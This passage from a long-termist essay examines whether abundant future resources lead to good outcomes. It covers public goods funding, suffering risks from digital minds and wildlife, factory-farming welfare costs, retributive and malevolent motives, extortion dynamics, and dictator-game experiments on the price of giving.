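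The main disadvantage of a tax is that it also takes money from people who don't value what it pays for. If four billion of the ten billion people in the second example didn't care about the shared good, the other six billion would still vote for everyone to give up $9,900. Each of the four billion would be left with $100, and their utility would fall from 260 to 10. Friedman worried about a similar problem, in which a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and saw no remedy but the voters' self-restraint. Voluntary contracts would be fairer if they worked, because each group could fund what its own members valued.

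A tax also needs a government with authority over the people it taxes. If a million independent states each controlled a galaxy, they would face the same free-rider problem as a million individual owners. Forethought therefore opposes highly fragmented government as well as concentrated power, and would keep one or a few governments that can tax people to fund shared goods.

### Cooperation without contact

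Some people might have a reason to fund shared goods without any contract or tax. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, even if the action doesn't cause it. A large enough universe probably contains huge numbers of distant agents who make decisions in similar ways. An owner who creates copies of themselves gets evidence that those agents are also pursuing private projects, which the owner doesn't value. An owner who funds the shared good gets evidence that the others are funding it too. Forethought argues that this could be a strong reason to give, even for a single ruler. It would also remove the temptation to free-ride, since anyone who kept their own resources would have to expect similar agents to keep theirs. But according to causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, so what unreachable agents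 do gives no reason to cooperate. For people who accept evidential reasoning, the strength of this reason depends largely on how many of these agents share the owner's general values but not the private ones, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree with each other about this.

### What people would agree to fund

If people can coordinate, the aim they share may matter more than how much they care about it. They might each be willing to contribute a little to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to keep vast regions of space as nature reserves where nobody ever lives. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But it warns that a group with a shared aim may be easier to threaten.

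People might also coordinate with those most like them instead of with everyone. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to their own copies, 0.01 if it goes to their nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to something everybody values. To this nationalist, an agreement with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten million (0.01 times a billion), while an agreement with all ten billion people is worth only one million (0.0001 times ten billion), so they prefer the narrower agreement. Even an agreement among all humans might fund only happy minds like human minds, when other kinds of mind could flourish more with the same resources.

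Cooperation could even make the future worse than selfishness would. In the first example, the million owners fail to agree and fill their galaxies with blissful copies of themselves. If their shared aim were to leave galaxies as untouched wilderness, an agreement would leave all the galaxies empty, and each owner would consider this a thousand times better.

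## Indifference and competing aims

Abundance would let people have everything they want, and some of those things may hurt others as a side effect. A galaxy left untouched would at least contain no suffering. If its owner loved nature enough to stock it with wild animals, those animals might suffer a great deal, even though the owner wished them no harm.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates that if humans or their descendants settle space, there is about a 70% chance they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He counts only suffering, so even if he is right, there could be enough happiness to make the future good on balance.

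One of his reasons is energy. Living things on a planet capture a tiny fraction of their star's output, and a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds than nature supports. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose a civilisation used all of the Sun's light for computing, and the computing caused a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as sunlight does through life on Earth. Total suffering would still rise about 2,000-fold. But nobody knows whether a millionth is a reasonable guess, and if the computers felt nothing, they would add no suffering.

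### Workers, simulations and wildlife

People who want work done may create sentient tools without realising it. Tomasik worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. An engineer might use a component that learns from rewards and penalties simply because it runs a factory well. Anyone who wants cheap output would have a reason to use such a component, and Tomasik thinks even a machine whose only goal was making paperclips might use one. To prevent this, a slightly altruistic owner would have to suspect that software with no face or voice can feel something, then pay for an investigation and perhaps for a redesign that made the software less productive.

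Simulations could cause suffering in a similar way. To estimate how common aliens are, scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, including countless animals that die in pain soon after birth. In a conflict, strategists might simulate thousands of possible wars in detail. Other people might simulate nature for its beauty or keep simulated pets. These simulations would require only computing power, which would be plentiful.

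To prevent the harm, someone would have to ask whether the simulated creatures were conscious, and then accept a cruder simulation or remove the pain. A person who just wants to look at a forest might lose very little by doing this. A strategist could lose much more, because a simulation that accurately predicts how soldiers behave under fire may have to reproduce whatever makes them afraid.

People who spread wildlife beyond Earth may cause harm while believing they are doing good. Tomasik quotes the writer Marshall Savage, who in 1994 urged humanity to spread life among the stars and grow forests in sterile places, and thought it would be a terrible crime not to. But many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die early and often painfully. This is one reason Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average wild animal's welfare may be negative.

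Preventing wild animals from suffering on other planets would take no resources, since people could just not seed the planets with life. But they would give up a living galaxy, which they might value more than money, and they would have to recognize the suffering in something they find beautiful. Repairing the harm afterwards could be much harder. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, but Tomasik points out that capsules that seed life would be easier to send than probes that could look after it.

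He doesn't expect many people to support seeding other planets, and thinks digital minds may make it unnecessary to make barren planets habitable. Simulated animals may therefore be a bigger concern than living ones. He also suspects most future suffering could come from something nobody has thought of, which even a generous person can't set money aside to prevent.

### What cheaper suffering costs today

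Factory farming is a test of how well weak concern prevents incidental harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that three or four farmed land animals are alive for every human, and that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Most people who buy the meat and eggs don't want the animals to suffer, and in rich countries they could prevent some of the suffering for very little money.

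In the European Union, 135 million laying hens, or 34.5% of the total, lived in cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). A leaked draft law, which the European Commission is due to present on 9 December 2026, would phase out the cages and end the routine killing of about 330 million newly hatched male chicks a year. The Commission provisionally estimates that both changes together would add 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg and about 0.53% to the price in shops. For someone who eats an egg every day, 0.3 cents an egg comes to about €1.10 a year.

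Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. In November 2026 an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports. The leaked draft would give farms that already use cages 12 years to convert, possibly until 2040. If they converted at a steady pace, hens would spend a combined 800 million or so more years in cages, and the delay would save each shopper roughly a euro a year.

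Helping chickens raised for meat would cost more. Companies that sign the European Chicken Commitment promise, among other things, to use slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system on economics* calculates that these standards add an average of 46 euro cents, or 19.4%, to the cost of producing a kilogram of meat across six EU countries.

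The EU will consume about 11.2 million tonnes of chicken in 2026, or about 25 kg per person, according to Zootecnica International's *European Union*. The reform would cost each person about €7 a year if that weight refers to whole carcasses, and about €12 if it refers to cut meat. Even €12 is only 0.04% of a €30,000 income.

An article summarised by the Stockholm Environment Institute estimates that birds of slower-growing breeds endure at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain. The Wageningen figures imply that raising one of these birds to a slaughter weight of 2.5 kg would cost about 48 cents more, so preventing an hour of intense pain would cost about 1.5 cents.

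In a survey by the animal charity RSPCA, 87% of respondents wanted supermarkets to stop selling fast-growing chickens, but these still make up around nine in ten of the chickens eaten in Britain. Both figures come from Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026), a column by the head of an animal-rights group.

The gap is smaller for eggs in the United States. The Humane League's *2026 Eggsposé* (2026) reports that 85% of Americans find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages. About 48% of the country's laying hens were cage-free by May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*.

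### Why concern often doesn't lead to action

One explanation is that a packet of chicken breasts doesn't show shoppers how the bird lived. The column says that most people in Britain have no idea how common fast-growing breeds are. But information alone may not change much. Tomasik notes that many brilliant people know what farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

People may keep eating meat out of habit. Lentils usually cost less than chicken, so people who eat meat aren't doing it to save money. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that meat consumption per person has grown for more than 50 years, while the world has become much richer. Reforms that let people keep eating the same foods seem to have done better than appeals to give them up.

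Price probably matters too. Cage-free eggs cost little more than others, and nearly two-thirds of the EU's hens live outside cages. Meat from slower-growing chickens costs much more and is still rare in Britain. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because it involves different countries and products.

Coordination explains more of the pattern. A shopper who buys better chicken helps only a few birds, and may be willing to pay extra only if everyone else does. The people in the RSPCA survey wanted supermarkets to stop selling fast-growing chickens, which would affect every customer. Someone could sincerely want that and still buy the cheapest chicken on the shelf.

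When people do coordinate, farming practices can change quickly. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* reports that the share of American hens that were cage-free rose from 12.9% in 2017 to 24% at the end of 2021, and credits state laws and company policies. Poultry Times lists ten states with cage-free laws. Dutch supermarkets have stopped selling the fastest-growing chickens, and Norway's chicken industry has said it will stop using them by the end of 2027.

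Companies can also abandon voluntary agreements. In February 2026, eighteen restaurant and hospitality brands, including KFC, Burger King and Nando's, withdrew from the British version of the chicken pledge. Ryan (2026) reports that they didn't think they could meet its standards with their current supply chains. The Humane League's British branch, THL UK, already knew before the withdrawals that companies had made minimal progress on changing breeds.

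People can tell a survey that they oppose cruelty without paying anything, so some of the gap between what they say and what they buy may mean that they care less than they say. Fewer than 87% might support a ban if the question mentioned a 19% increase in production costs. But the American figures suggest that even fairly weak concern can help a great many animals once it leads to laws and company policies.

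Digital workers might find it harder to attract that concern than chickens do. People can recognise pain in a limping bird, and campaigners can photograph it. A digital worker may show no sign of suffering that anybody would recognise, and its owner may live in a galaxy with no other voters or customers to object.

Greater wealth also won't necessarily reduce the share of resources needed to prevent suffering. Someone who becomes ten times as rich but eats the same amount of chicken can pay for better chicken welfare with a tenth of the share of income it took before. But a galaxy owner who becomes ten times as rich may also have ten times as many sentient workers, so making all their lives painless would take the same share as before. Suppose that share is 1%. An owner who gives only a millionth of their resources to others can then protect just one worker in 10,000, however many galaxies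 they have.

### Substitutes, actors and offsets

Optimists can reply that technology will make many of these harms unnecessary. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect plant-based or lab-grown meat to become more efficient than raising animals, though they don't consider the end of factory farming certain. Hatcheries can already avoid killing male chicks by identifying the sex of embryos. The Commission thinks this would add about 0.1 cents to the cost of an egg.

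If a substitute for an animal product is cheaper and just as good, even people who care nothing about animals will switch to it. The improvement then depends on whether the cheapest method is harmless, not on altruism. Weak concern can help when the harmless method costs slightly more. It will help much less if sentient minds turn out to be far better at some jobs than anything that can't suffer.

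Suffering may be easier to remove from entertainment than from research. In the exchange that followed his post about the Locusts, Shulman suggested that violent simulations could use "perfect actor" programs, which would enjoy pretending to be in pain. A character could also be a puppet that feels nothing. Most audiences would presumably be just as happy with an actor, but an actor would not help a scientist who wants to learn how real suffering affects a mind.

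Shulman also suggested that people would pay to offset any remaining harm, as they buy carbon offsets today or once bought indulgences from the Catholic Church. Offsets could be very cheap because the suffering would be only a by-product. If each unit of resources spent on entertainment causes one unit of suffering, and each unit spent on hedonium produces 1,000 units of happiness, people could match the suffering by spending 0.1% as much on hedonium as on entertainment.

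If most people didn't contribute, a passionate minority could provide the whole offset. If that minority held only 1% of all resources and everyone else spent the rest on entertainment, the offset would take about a tenth of the minority's resources. A committed altruist could give that much, but it's 100,000 times the share that the owner in the original example gave away.

An offset also doesn't help the minds that suffer, and anyone who wouldn't press Tomasik's button would probably think that happiness elsewhere doesn't make up for those minds' pain. On suffering-focused views, a better offset would be to prevent at least as much suffering somewhere else. That would work as long as people could prevent other suffering with few resources.

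Tomasik proposes a bargain in which people who worry about suffering stop opposing space settlement, and the settlers agree not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. If these safeguards required little sacrifice from the settlers, even a small group might have enough influence to get them. This may be the optimists' best reply because it doesn't require most people to care about suffering, though someone would still have to identify the harm correctly before the settlers leave.

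### Kindness aimed at the wrong thing

Sincere altruists could also be wrong about which minds can feel. An owner who wrongly believes digital minds are conscious might fill 100,000 stars with programs that appear blissful but feel nothing. One who makes the opposite mistake might give the stars to happy biological people and let suffering machines do all their work.

People who agree on which animals are conscious may still disagree about how much each one counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled what would happen if a civilisation like ours spread through space and took its animals along. The result was good on balance when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much under the first rule but a thousandth as much under the second, which therefore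 gives the suffering of wild animals much more weight. Two equally kind people who use different rules could therefore spend their fortunes on opposite goals, one promoting space settlement and the other trying to prevent it.

It can also be hard to tell what is good for a being, even when nobody doubts that it can suffer. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* explains that slower-growing chickens live about 15 days longer than fast-growing ones. If each day were nearly as painful for them as for fast-growing chickens, switching breeds would only prolong the birds' suffering. Researchers had to estimate how long the birds spend in pain and how intense the pain is before concluding that the slower-growing breeds are better off.

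Good aims can also conflict. The Wageningen researchers found that, in the Netherlands, the higher standards increase greenhouse gas emissions by 11% per kilogram of meat, mainly because slower-growing birds eat more feed. The companies that left the chicken pledge said they wanted to balance welfare with environmental concerns and pressure on supply, according to Nation.Cymru's *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge*. Their explanation may be partly an excuse to save money, but someone who cares about both chickens and the climate does have to weigh one against the other.

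Greater wealth doesn't correct these errors. If a donor spends g units and each unit actually does v units of good, the total good is vg. Wealth increases g but doesn't change v. If v is zero because the minds feel nothing, giving a million galaxies achieves no more than giving one star. If v is negative because the minds are suffering, the larger gift does far more harm. Donors decide how much to give based on how much good they *believe* each unit does, so they can give as much when they are confidently wrong as when they are right.

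Wealth makes it easier to look for mistakes, since even a huge research programme on consciousness would use very little of a gift of 100,000 stars. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to have more intelligence, better evidence and more time to reflect on morality than we do, but they acknowledge that some may not care about moral reflection. A donor who is certain that a living galaxy is better than an empty one has no reason to fund a study of whether the animals in it enjoy their lives. Research may also be unable to answer some questions, such as how much a small mind should count.

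A donor who recognises that they don't know which of ten designs for a happy mind works could give each design 10,000 stars. If only one works and the other nine produce minds that feel nothing, the gift still creates a hundred trillion good lives, at ten billion per star. But if one of the other nine produces minds that suffer as intensely as the successful ones flourish, their suffering may cancel out the good.

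## Spite, punishment and threats

A donor who unknowingly creates suffering minds would presumably stop on finding out, but an owner who wanted the minds to suffer would not. Abundance lets the owner act on that wish with as small a share of their resources as a kind wish would take. Even if the wish were faint, the owner might use a millionth of a galaxy, which could support a thousand trillion happy lives, to create as many wretched ones.

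This mirror argument has the same form as the original:

1. Resources will be vast for each controller.
2. Some controllers will want others to suffer, at least a little.
3. Their wants for themselves will leave a surplus, or they will spend a fixed share on harming others.
4. What they fund will cause the suffering they intend.
5. Equally cheap kind motives will not cancel it.

Therefore the future is bad in expectation.

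In both arguments, the same surplus remains once selfish wants are met, so as much is available for cruelty as for kindness. The fourth premise may be easier to satisfy for cruelty, since suffering seems to require fewer conditions than a good life. An optimist therefore has to show that cruel controllers will be rarer than kind ones, will own less, or can be stopped by others.

The same person can also be both kind and cruel. Suppose a controller's utility is ln x + kg + md, where d is spending on making others suffer and m is the strength of that wish. If m is a tenth of k, a unit spent on kindness always adds more utility than a unit spent on cruelty, so the controller spends nothing on cruelty. If m is slightly larger than k, the whole surplus goes to cruelty. If the controller instead spends a fixed share on each motive, the weaker one still receives resources. For example, someone who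 spends a millionth of a galaxy on helping others and a hundred-millionth on hurting them uses 100,000 stars to help and 1,000 to hurt.

Deliberate harm may also become a larger share of all harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about movements such as Nazism, points out that technology has greatly reduced deaths from infection and starvation since 1800. If people gain almost complete control over their surroundings, most of the remaining harm could be deliberate. Factory farming is a counterexample, because it grew over the same period and few people want the animals to suffer.

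### Whether opposed preferences are rare

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents will want with what we would want after careful reflection. Future preferences are *parallel* to ours if the two agree, and *orthogonal* if future agents value things we are neutral about and are neutral about things we value. They are *anti-parallel* if future agents consider good exactly what we consider bad.

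They expect parallel and orthogonal preferences to be common and opposed ones to be rare. If future agents reflect on morality, they will probably agree with us at least partly. If they don't, they could want so many different things that they are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want. A machine that only wants paperclips, for example, has no particular dislike of happy people.

This is a good argument about minds whose aims have nothing to do with ours, but hostile people don't choose their aims at random. Someone who hates a group, or plans to threaten it, finds out what its members care about and wants the reverse. The number of other things they could have wanted doesn't make this less likely.

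Orthogonal preferences can also lead to conflict, though people can often resolve it. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, and some animal advocates want to end the suffering in them, so they may disagree about every forest. But conservationists don't value the suffering itself. If technology could remove it and leave the ecosystem intact, both sides could get what they want, which would be impossible if one side wanted the animals to suffer.

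The evidence about people today is more reassuring. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most people would prefer humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, and that fewer have a general preference for suffering. Some government budgets clearly serve altruistic aims, while it's hard to name one that exists to cause harm for its own sake, apart perhaps from part of military spending. (Prisons may be a better example, because many voters want them to punish people as well as to keep others safe.)

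In one calculation, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposed ones, a ratio they call a wild guess. In the earlier example, altruists with 1% of the resources brought total welfare to 901 units. If cruel people used a fortieth as much as the altruists and were as efficient at causing harm as the altruists were at doing good, the total would fall only to about 876. If they were 40 times as efficient, it would fall to −99.

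### Sadism and revenge

People who harm others on purpose have different motives, and abundance affects each of them differently.

| Motive | What the person wants | When they have enough | Would payment stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | Pleasure from others' suffering | When they can't enjoy any more | Probably |
| Revenge | Suffering for people who wronged them | When those people have suffered enough | Sometimes |
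| Deserved punishment | Suffering for everyone who is guilty | Possibly never | Rarely |
| Strategic threat | A concession | When further threats stop working | Yes, but it encourages more threats |

Sadists in the ordinary sense get pleasure from causing pain, and one person can watch only so much of it in a day. A sadist who owned a galaxy might therefore use very little of it for cruelty. This limit would disappear if the sadist made copies of themselves and each copy wanted its own victims. It would also not apply to someone who wanted suffering to exist whether or not they saw it.

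Revenge usually has particular targets. By Bostrom's figures, one star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds, so its owner could torment simulations of ten billion enemies for as long as the star shone using only a quadrillionth of its output. An altruist could use the same star to support a quadrillion times as many happy minds. Both motives take few resources to satisfy, but unlike an altruist, who can create new people to benefit, a vengeful person has no reason to create new enemies.

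So revenge could be common and the suffering it causes could still be far smaller than the happiness altruists create. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that the two would cancel out. But it doesn't reassure people who think no amount of happiness can make up for ten billion people in endless torment, and it's weaker if the enemy is a whole civilisation as populous as the altruists' own.

### Punishment without end

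*Retributivism* is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people are at least partly retributivist, but they usually want to punish only a small number of serious wrongdoers, and not with extreme or permanent suffering. Fanatics may drop both limits, because they are certain they are right, regard their opponents as evil and accept any means of defeating them. Some think everyone who disagrees with them deserves to be punished.

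*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey on how many people would go this far. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One statement in the survey was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it, so that all evil people would suffer extremely forever. To count as "consistent and concerning", participants had to agree with that statement, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of all people deserve this.

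Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were 7% to 11% in the first three countries and 16% to 23% in the other three when the statement was that participants would personally create a system of unending pain for people who deserve it.

These figures may be much too high. The samples came from online surveys and didn't represent whole populations, many participants gave inconsistent answers, and saying yes to a strange hypothetical question is very different from building a hell. Random clicking probably isn't the main problem. A random clicker would agree with the statement three times in seven and would nearly always say that at least 1% of people deserve endless pain. If there were ten possible durations, only about 4% of random clickers would meet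 all three conditions. But people who always picked the most extreme answer would all meet them.

The results don't seem to come mainly from sadism or religion. Support for creating hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with a measure of sadism, where 1 is a perfect correlation. China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was in the higher group, and Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim, was in the lower one. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for his compassionate view of human nature, has described his fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell.

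Christianity and Islam teach that judgement belongs to God, and the researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people should build a hell. Many believers expect God to save everyone eventually, or to destroy the wicked instead of tormenting them. The danger would come from people who misread their scriptures and try to fulfil their prophecies. The armed group ISIS fought hard for Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a great battle.

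Punishing even a small share of people forever could outweigh a great deal of happiness. If 1% of all people suffer forever and everyone else is happy, the total is negative when the suffering is more than 99 times as intense as the average happy person's happiness. A quarter of the survey's participants said that 7% or more of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and at 7% the suffering would need to be only about 13 times as intense. The number of people punished would also grow with the population, unlike in revenge on a fixed list of enemies. But believers in this kind of punishment would need power over everyone they considered guilty, which they wouldn't have if they controlled only their own galaxies.

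It's hard to learn from history how many people want suffering for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics. In the comments, one reader objected that the Mongols committed enormous atrocities because they wanted an empire, not because they thought their enemies were evil. The reply was that someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. That seems right, but it also means that death counts are poor evidence of how many killers would have wanted their victims to suffer forever.

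### Rulers whom no law restrains

Laws forbid hurting people, but they don't forbid helping them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a society in which 5% of people want to torment some powerless group and 95% want nobody to. Fewer than 5% will actually do it, because the majority will make it illegal. (How people respond when harming others becomes more costly is something the experiments in the next section test.)

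The law can't protect people from a cruel majority. If most voters thought that heretics deserved endless pain, the state might provide it and tax everyone to pay for it. Nor can anyone enforce the law against people whom nobody can defeat. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion, but its leaders have been able to abuse their people for decades, partly because they could do enormous damage to any country that intervened. If defence is easier than attack in space, the owner of a single galaxy might be equally safe. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

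No law constrains a sole ruler, and the people who become rulers may be crueller than average. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine four traits that tend to occur together: sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). People with these traits often crave power and may be good at getting it. When a country is unstable, anyone unwilling to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage.

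Other leaders may not recognise such people in time. Churchill once said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

Suppose altruists outnumber cruel people by 40 to 1, but a cruel person is ten times as likely as an altruist to become ruler. Then the odds that the ruler is an altruist rather than a cruel person are only 4 to 1. If a single person will control everything, who seeks power matters much more than what most people want.

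Althaus and Baumann acknowledge several weaknesses in the historical evidence. We may be quicker to see cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and power itself may make people cruel. They also think ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than leaders' personalities have. But personality still seems to matter, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused far less harm.

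It's also unclear how much of a dictator's cruelty would survive abundance and complete security. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Albert Speer, one of Hitler's ministers, said that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him. Both dictators seem to have wanted more than obedience. But terror also helped them stay in power, and a ruler with no possible rivals would have less use for it.

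On the other hand, nobody could restrain or replace such a ruler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. A future dictator who could upload their mind to a computer might never die, and could use AI to detect and crush any resistance.

### Paying people not to be cruel

Where laws don't work, altruists might offer cruel people resources to stop. Suppose an owner values a star used for cruelty at 1.1 and a star used for art at 1. The owner would give up the cruelty in exchange for slightly more than a tenth of another star, which they could also use for art. If happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce, the altruist does about ten times as much good by preventing a star's worth of suffering this way as by using that tenth of a star to create happy minds.

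How much altruists must offer a star's owner to prevent cruelty depends on how much the owner prefers cruelty to their next-best use of the star, not on how much suffering it would cause. So altruists might stop most cruelty that owners only mildly prefer by offering very little. They would have much less success with people who think justice demands suffering, because fanatics often see any compromise as a betrayal.

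Sadists could also trade with altruists to get them to do less good. Suppose the altruists have 40 stars and care only about increasing total welfare and making art, while the sadists have one star and care only about reducing total welfare and making art. If each side agrees to use one star for art, total welfare stays at the equivalent of 39 stars, and both sides get more art. The agreement removes equal amounts of happiness and suffering, so the altruists still get most of what they want.

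Paying people not to be cruel gives others a reason to seem cruel. Someone who had never thought of tormenting anyone might start preparing to do it after learning what altruists would pay to prevent it. Altruists may not be able to tell this extortionist from a real sadist, who would cause the suffering even if they had no money. If people can alter their own preferences, an extortionist could even become a real sadist to make the threat convincing.

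### How a threat works

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless.

Suppose Bob would give up ten stars to prevent one star's worth of suffering.

1. Alice commits herself to filling one of her stars with suffering animals unless Bob gives her four stars.
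2. Bob thinks there is a 50% chance she will really do it. Refusing then has an expected cost, by his standards, of five stars.
3. Paying costs him only four stars, so he pays.

If Bob cared twice as much about the animals, refusing would be as bad for him as losing ten stars, and Alice could demand almost that many. If he didn't care, she would get nothing. Altruism therefore makes people vulnerable to threats. If their concern for others is linear, each additional star's worth of threatened suffering is as bad to them as the last, so there is no natural limit to what an extortionist can demand.

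Alice doesn't want animals to suffer, but she can gain from threatening Bob even if she doesn't succeed often. Suppose that whenever Bob refuses, there is a 50% chance that she carries out the threat, which uses up one star. She gains on average if he pays more than one time in nine. If he pays one time in five, she gains an average of 0.4 of a star. Bob loses an average of 0.8 of a star in payments and the equivalent of four stars in animal suffering, a total loss twelve times Alice's gain.

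Abundance makes such threats easier to carry out, because losing a star would make little difference to someone who owns a galaxy. Alice's main difficulty is that Bob may not believe her, since she gains nothing by hurting the animals once he has refused. An unbreakable contract to carry out the threat would solve this problem. The same technology that lets owners trust one another enough to fund shared goods would also let extortionists commit to their threats.

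Fanatics may be able to make credible threats without a contract. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a fanatic's threat to kill people is believable because the fanatic already thinks they deserve to die. For the same reason, they don't believe a promise to spare them if they cooperate. Victims who expect to suffer either way have no reason to give in, which makes conflict more likely.

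Bob could protect himself by committing never to pay. If Alice believed him, she would have no reason to threaten him. But if she had already committed to carrying out her threat, or thought he was bluffing, the animals would suffer. Everyone could instead agree to outlaw threats, but people who are good at extortion would lose from such a law, and MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would accept it or that it would last.

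Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less worried about extortion. They expect it to use few resources because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone. It is bad for everyone when both sides make threats and carry them out. But a one-sided threat can benefit the person who makes it, and altruists may be unwilling to threaten that person in return.

### What threats do to the gains from trade

Trade is one of the main ways a minority of altruists could improve the future. If most owners care only slightly about digital minds, for example, altruists could pay them to treat those minds much better. Threats could undo these gains even if nobody carried one out. If altruists started with 10% of all resources and lost half to extortion, they could do only half as much good.

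Threats that people do carry out could be much worse. Suppose altruists would achieve 10% of the best possible value without trade and 50% with it, but bargaining leads people to use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If those resources do as much harm as they could have done good, the future still has 49% of the best possible value. If they do 40 times as much harm, it has 10%, the same as without trade. If they do more than 50 times as much, the future is worse than an empty one.

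So the result depends on how much bad things matter compared with good ones, and on whether there is a limit to either. Views with a ceiling may apply it to the total or set separate limits for good and bad. *Convergence and Compromise* considers what would happen on different views if people used a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats:

| View of value | Result |
|---|---|
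| Ceiling on the total, bad things not much weightier than good | Near-best future likely |
| Ceiling on the total, bad things much weightier | Near-best future unlikely |
| Separate limits for good and bad, equally large | Total value of zero at most |
| Limit on good, with no limit or a much larger one on bad | Probably worse than nothing |
| No limit on good, bad things not much weightier | Near-best future uncertain |
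| No limit on good, bad things much weightier | Near-best future unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a near-best future on all the views that put an upper limit on value. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires sacrifices. But MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely, and there is little public research to build on, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

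Coordination could make extortion more profitable. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each would give up a thousandth of it to stop someone from filling another galaxy with suffering. An owner acting alone would hand over at most a thousandth of a galaxy to an extortionist, and would prefer that somebody else did. If a government could tax them all, they would together be willing to hand over up to 1,000 galaxies. According to Forethought's essay on moral public goods, this risk probably wouldn't outweigh the benefits of coordination for the owners themselves. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might disagree, because they would bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

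## What experiments show about the price of giving and the price of harming

Laws against cruelty and payments to cruel owners both work by making people give up more if they hurt others. Economists study how people respond to this kind of tradeoff by giving volunteers real money and letting them pay to raise or lower a stranger's earnings. The price of giving is what a volunteer must give up for the stranger to gain a dollar, and the price of harming is what a volunteer must give up for the stranger to lose one.

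### Giving at different prices

In a dictator game, one person divides money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving for 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided 40 to 100 tokens in each of eight or eleven situations. In one, a token was worth 10 cents to the student and 30 cents to the stranger, and in another these values were reversed. The experimenters then picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid it out.

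| Price of giving the stranger $1 | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| $4 (34 students only) | 9% |
| $3 | 20% |
| $2 | 21% |
| $1 | 17% to 24% |
| 50 cents | 30% to 32% |
| 33 cents | 32% |
| 25 cents (34 students only) | 37% |

If the students had spent a fixed share on giving, the percentage would be the same in every row. Instead, the share they gave rose modestly, from 20% to 32%, when the price of giving fell ninefold, from $3 to 33 cents.

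Individual students varied widely around these averages. About 23% kept everything at every price, and 14% always divided the tokens so that both people earned the same. Another 6% gave everything when the price was below $1 and nothing when it was above. The rest were less consistent, but assigning each of them to the nearest group makes 47% of all students mostly selfish, 30% mostly concerned with equal earnings, and 22% mostly concerned with the largest total.

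Cheaper giving affects these groups in opposite ways. Someone who wants equal earnings gives half their tokens when the price is $1, but only a fifth when it is 25 cents, because the stranger then receives more from each token. At a price of one cent, they would give 1%. Someone who wants the largest total would give everything at 25 cents or one cent.

To describe the students who didn't fit any group exactly, Andreoni and Miller also tried a formula that implies fixed-share spending at every price, but a more flexible formula fit better. In that formula, the share given depends on the price but not on how much money there is to divide. The students did give almost the same share of $6 (24%) as of $10 (23%), although the 34 who also divided $8 gave only 17% of it.

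The results best fit something close to fixed-share spending, with some adjustment for price. The students would have given a larger share of the larger sum if their selfish wants had been running out while their concern for others stayed linear, and a smaller share if that concern had reached a ceiling. But a difference of $4 is far too small to show what happens when people become very rich.

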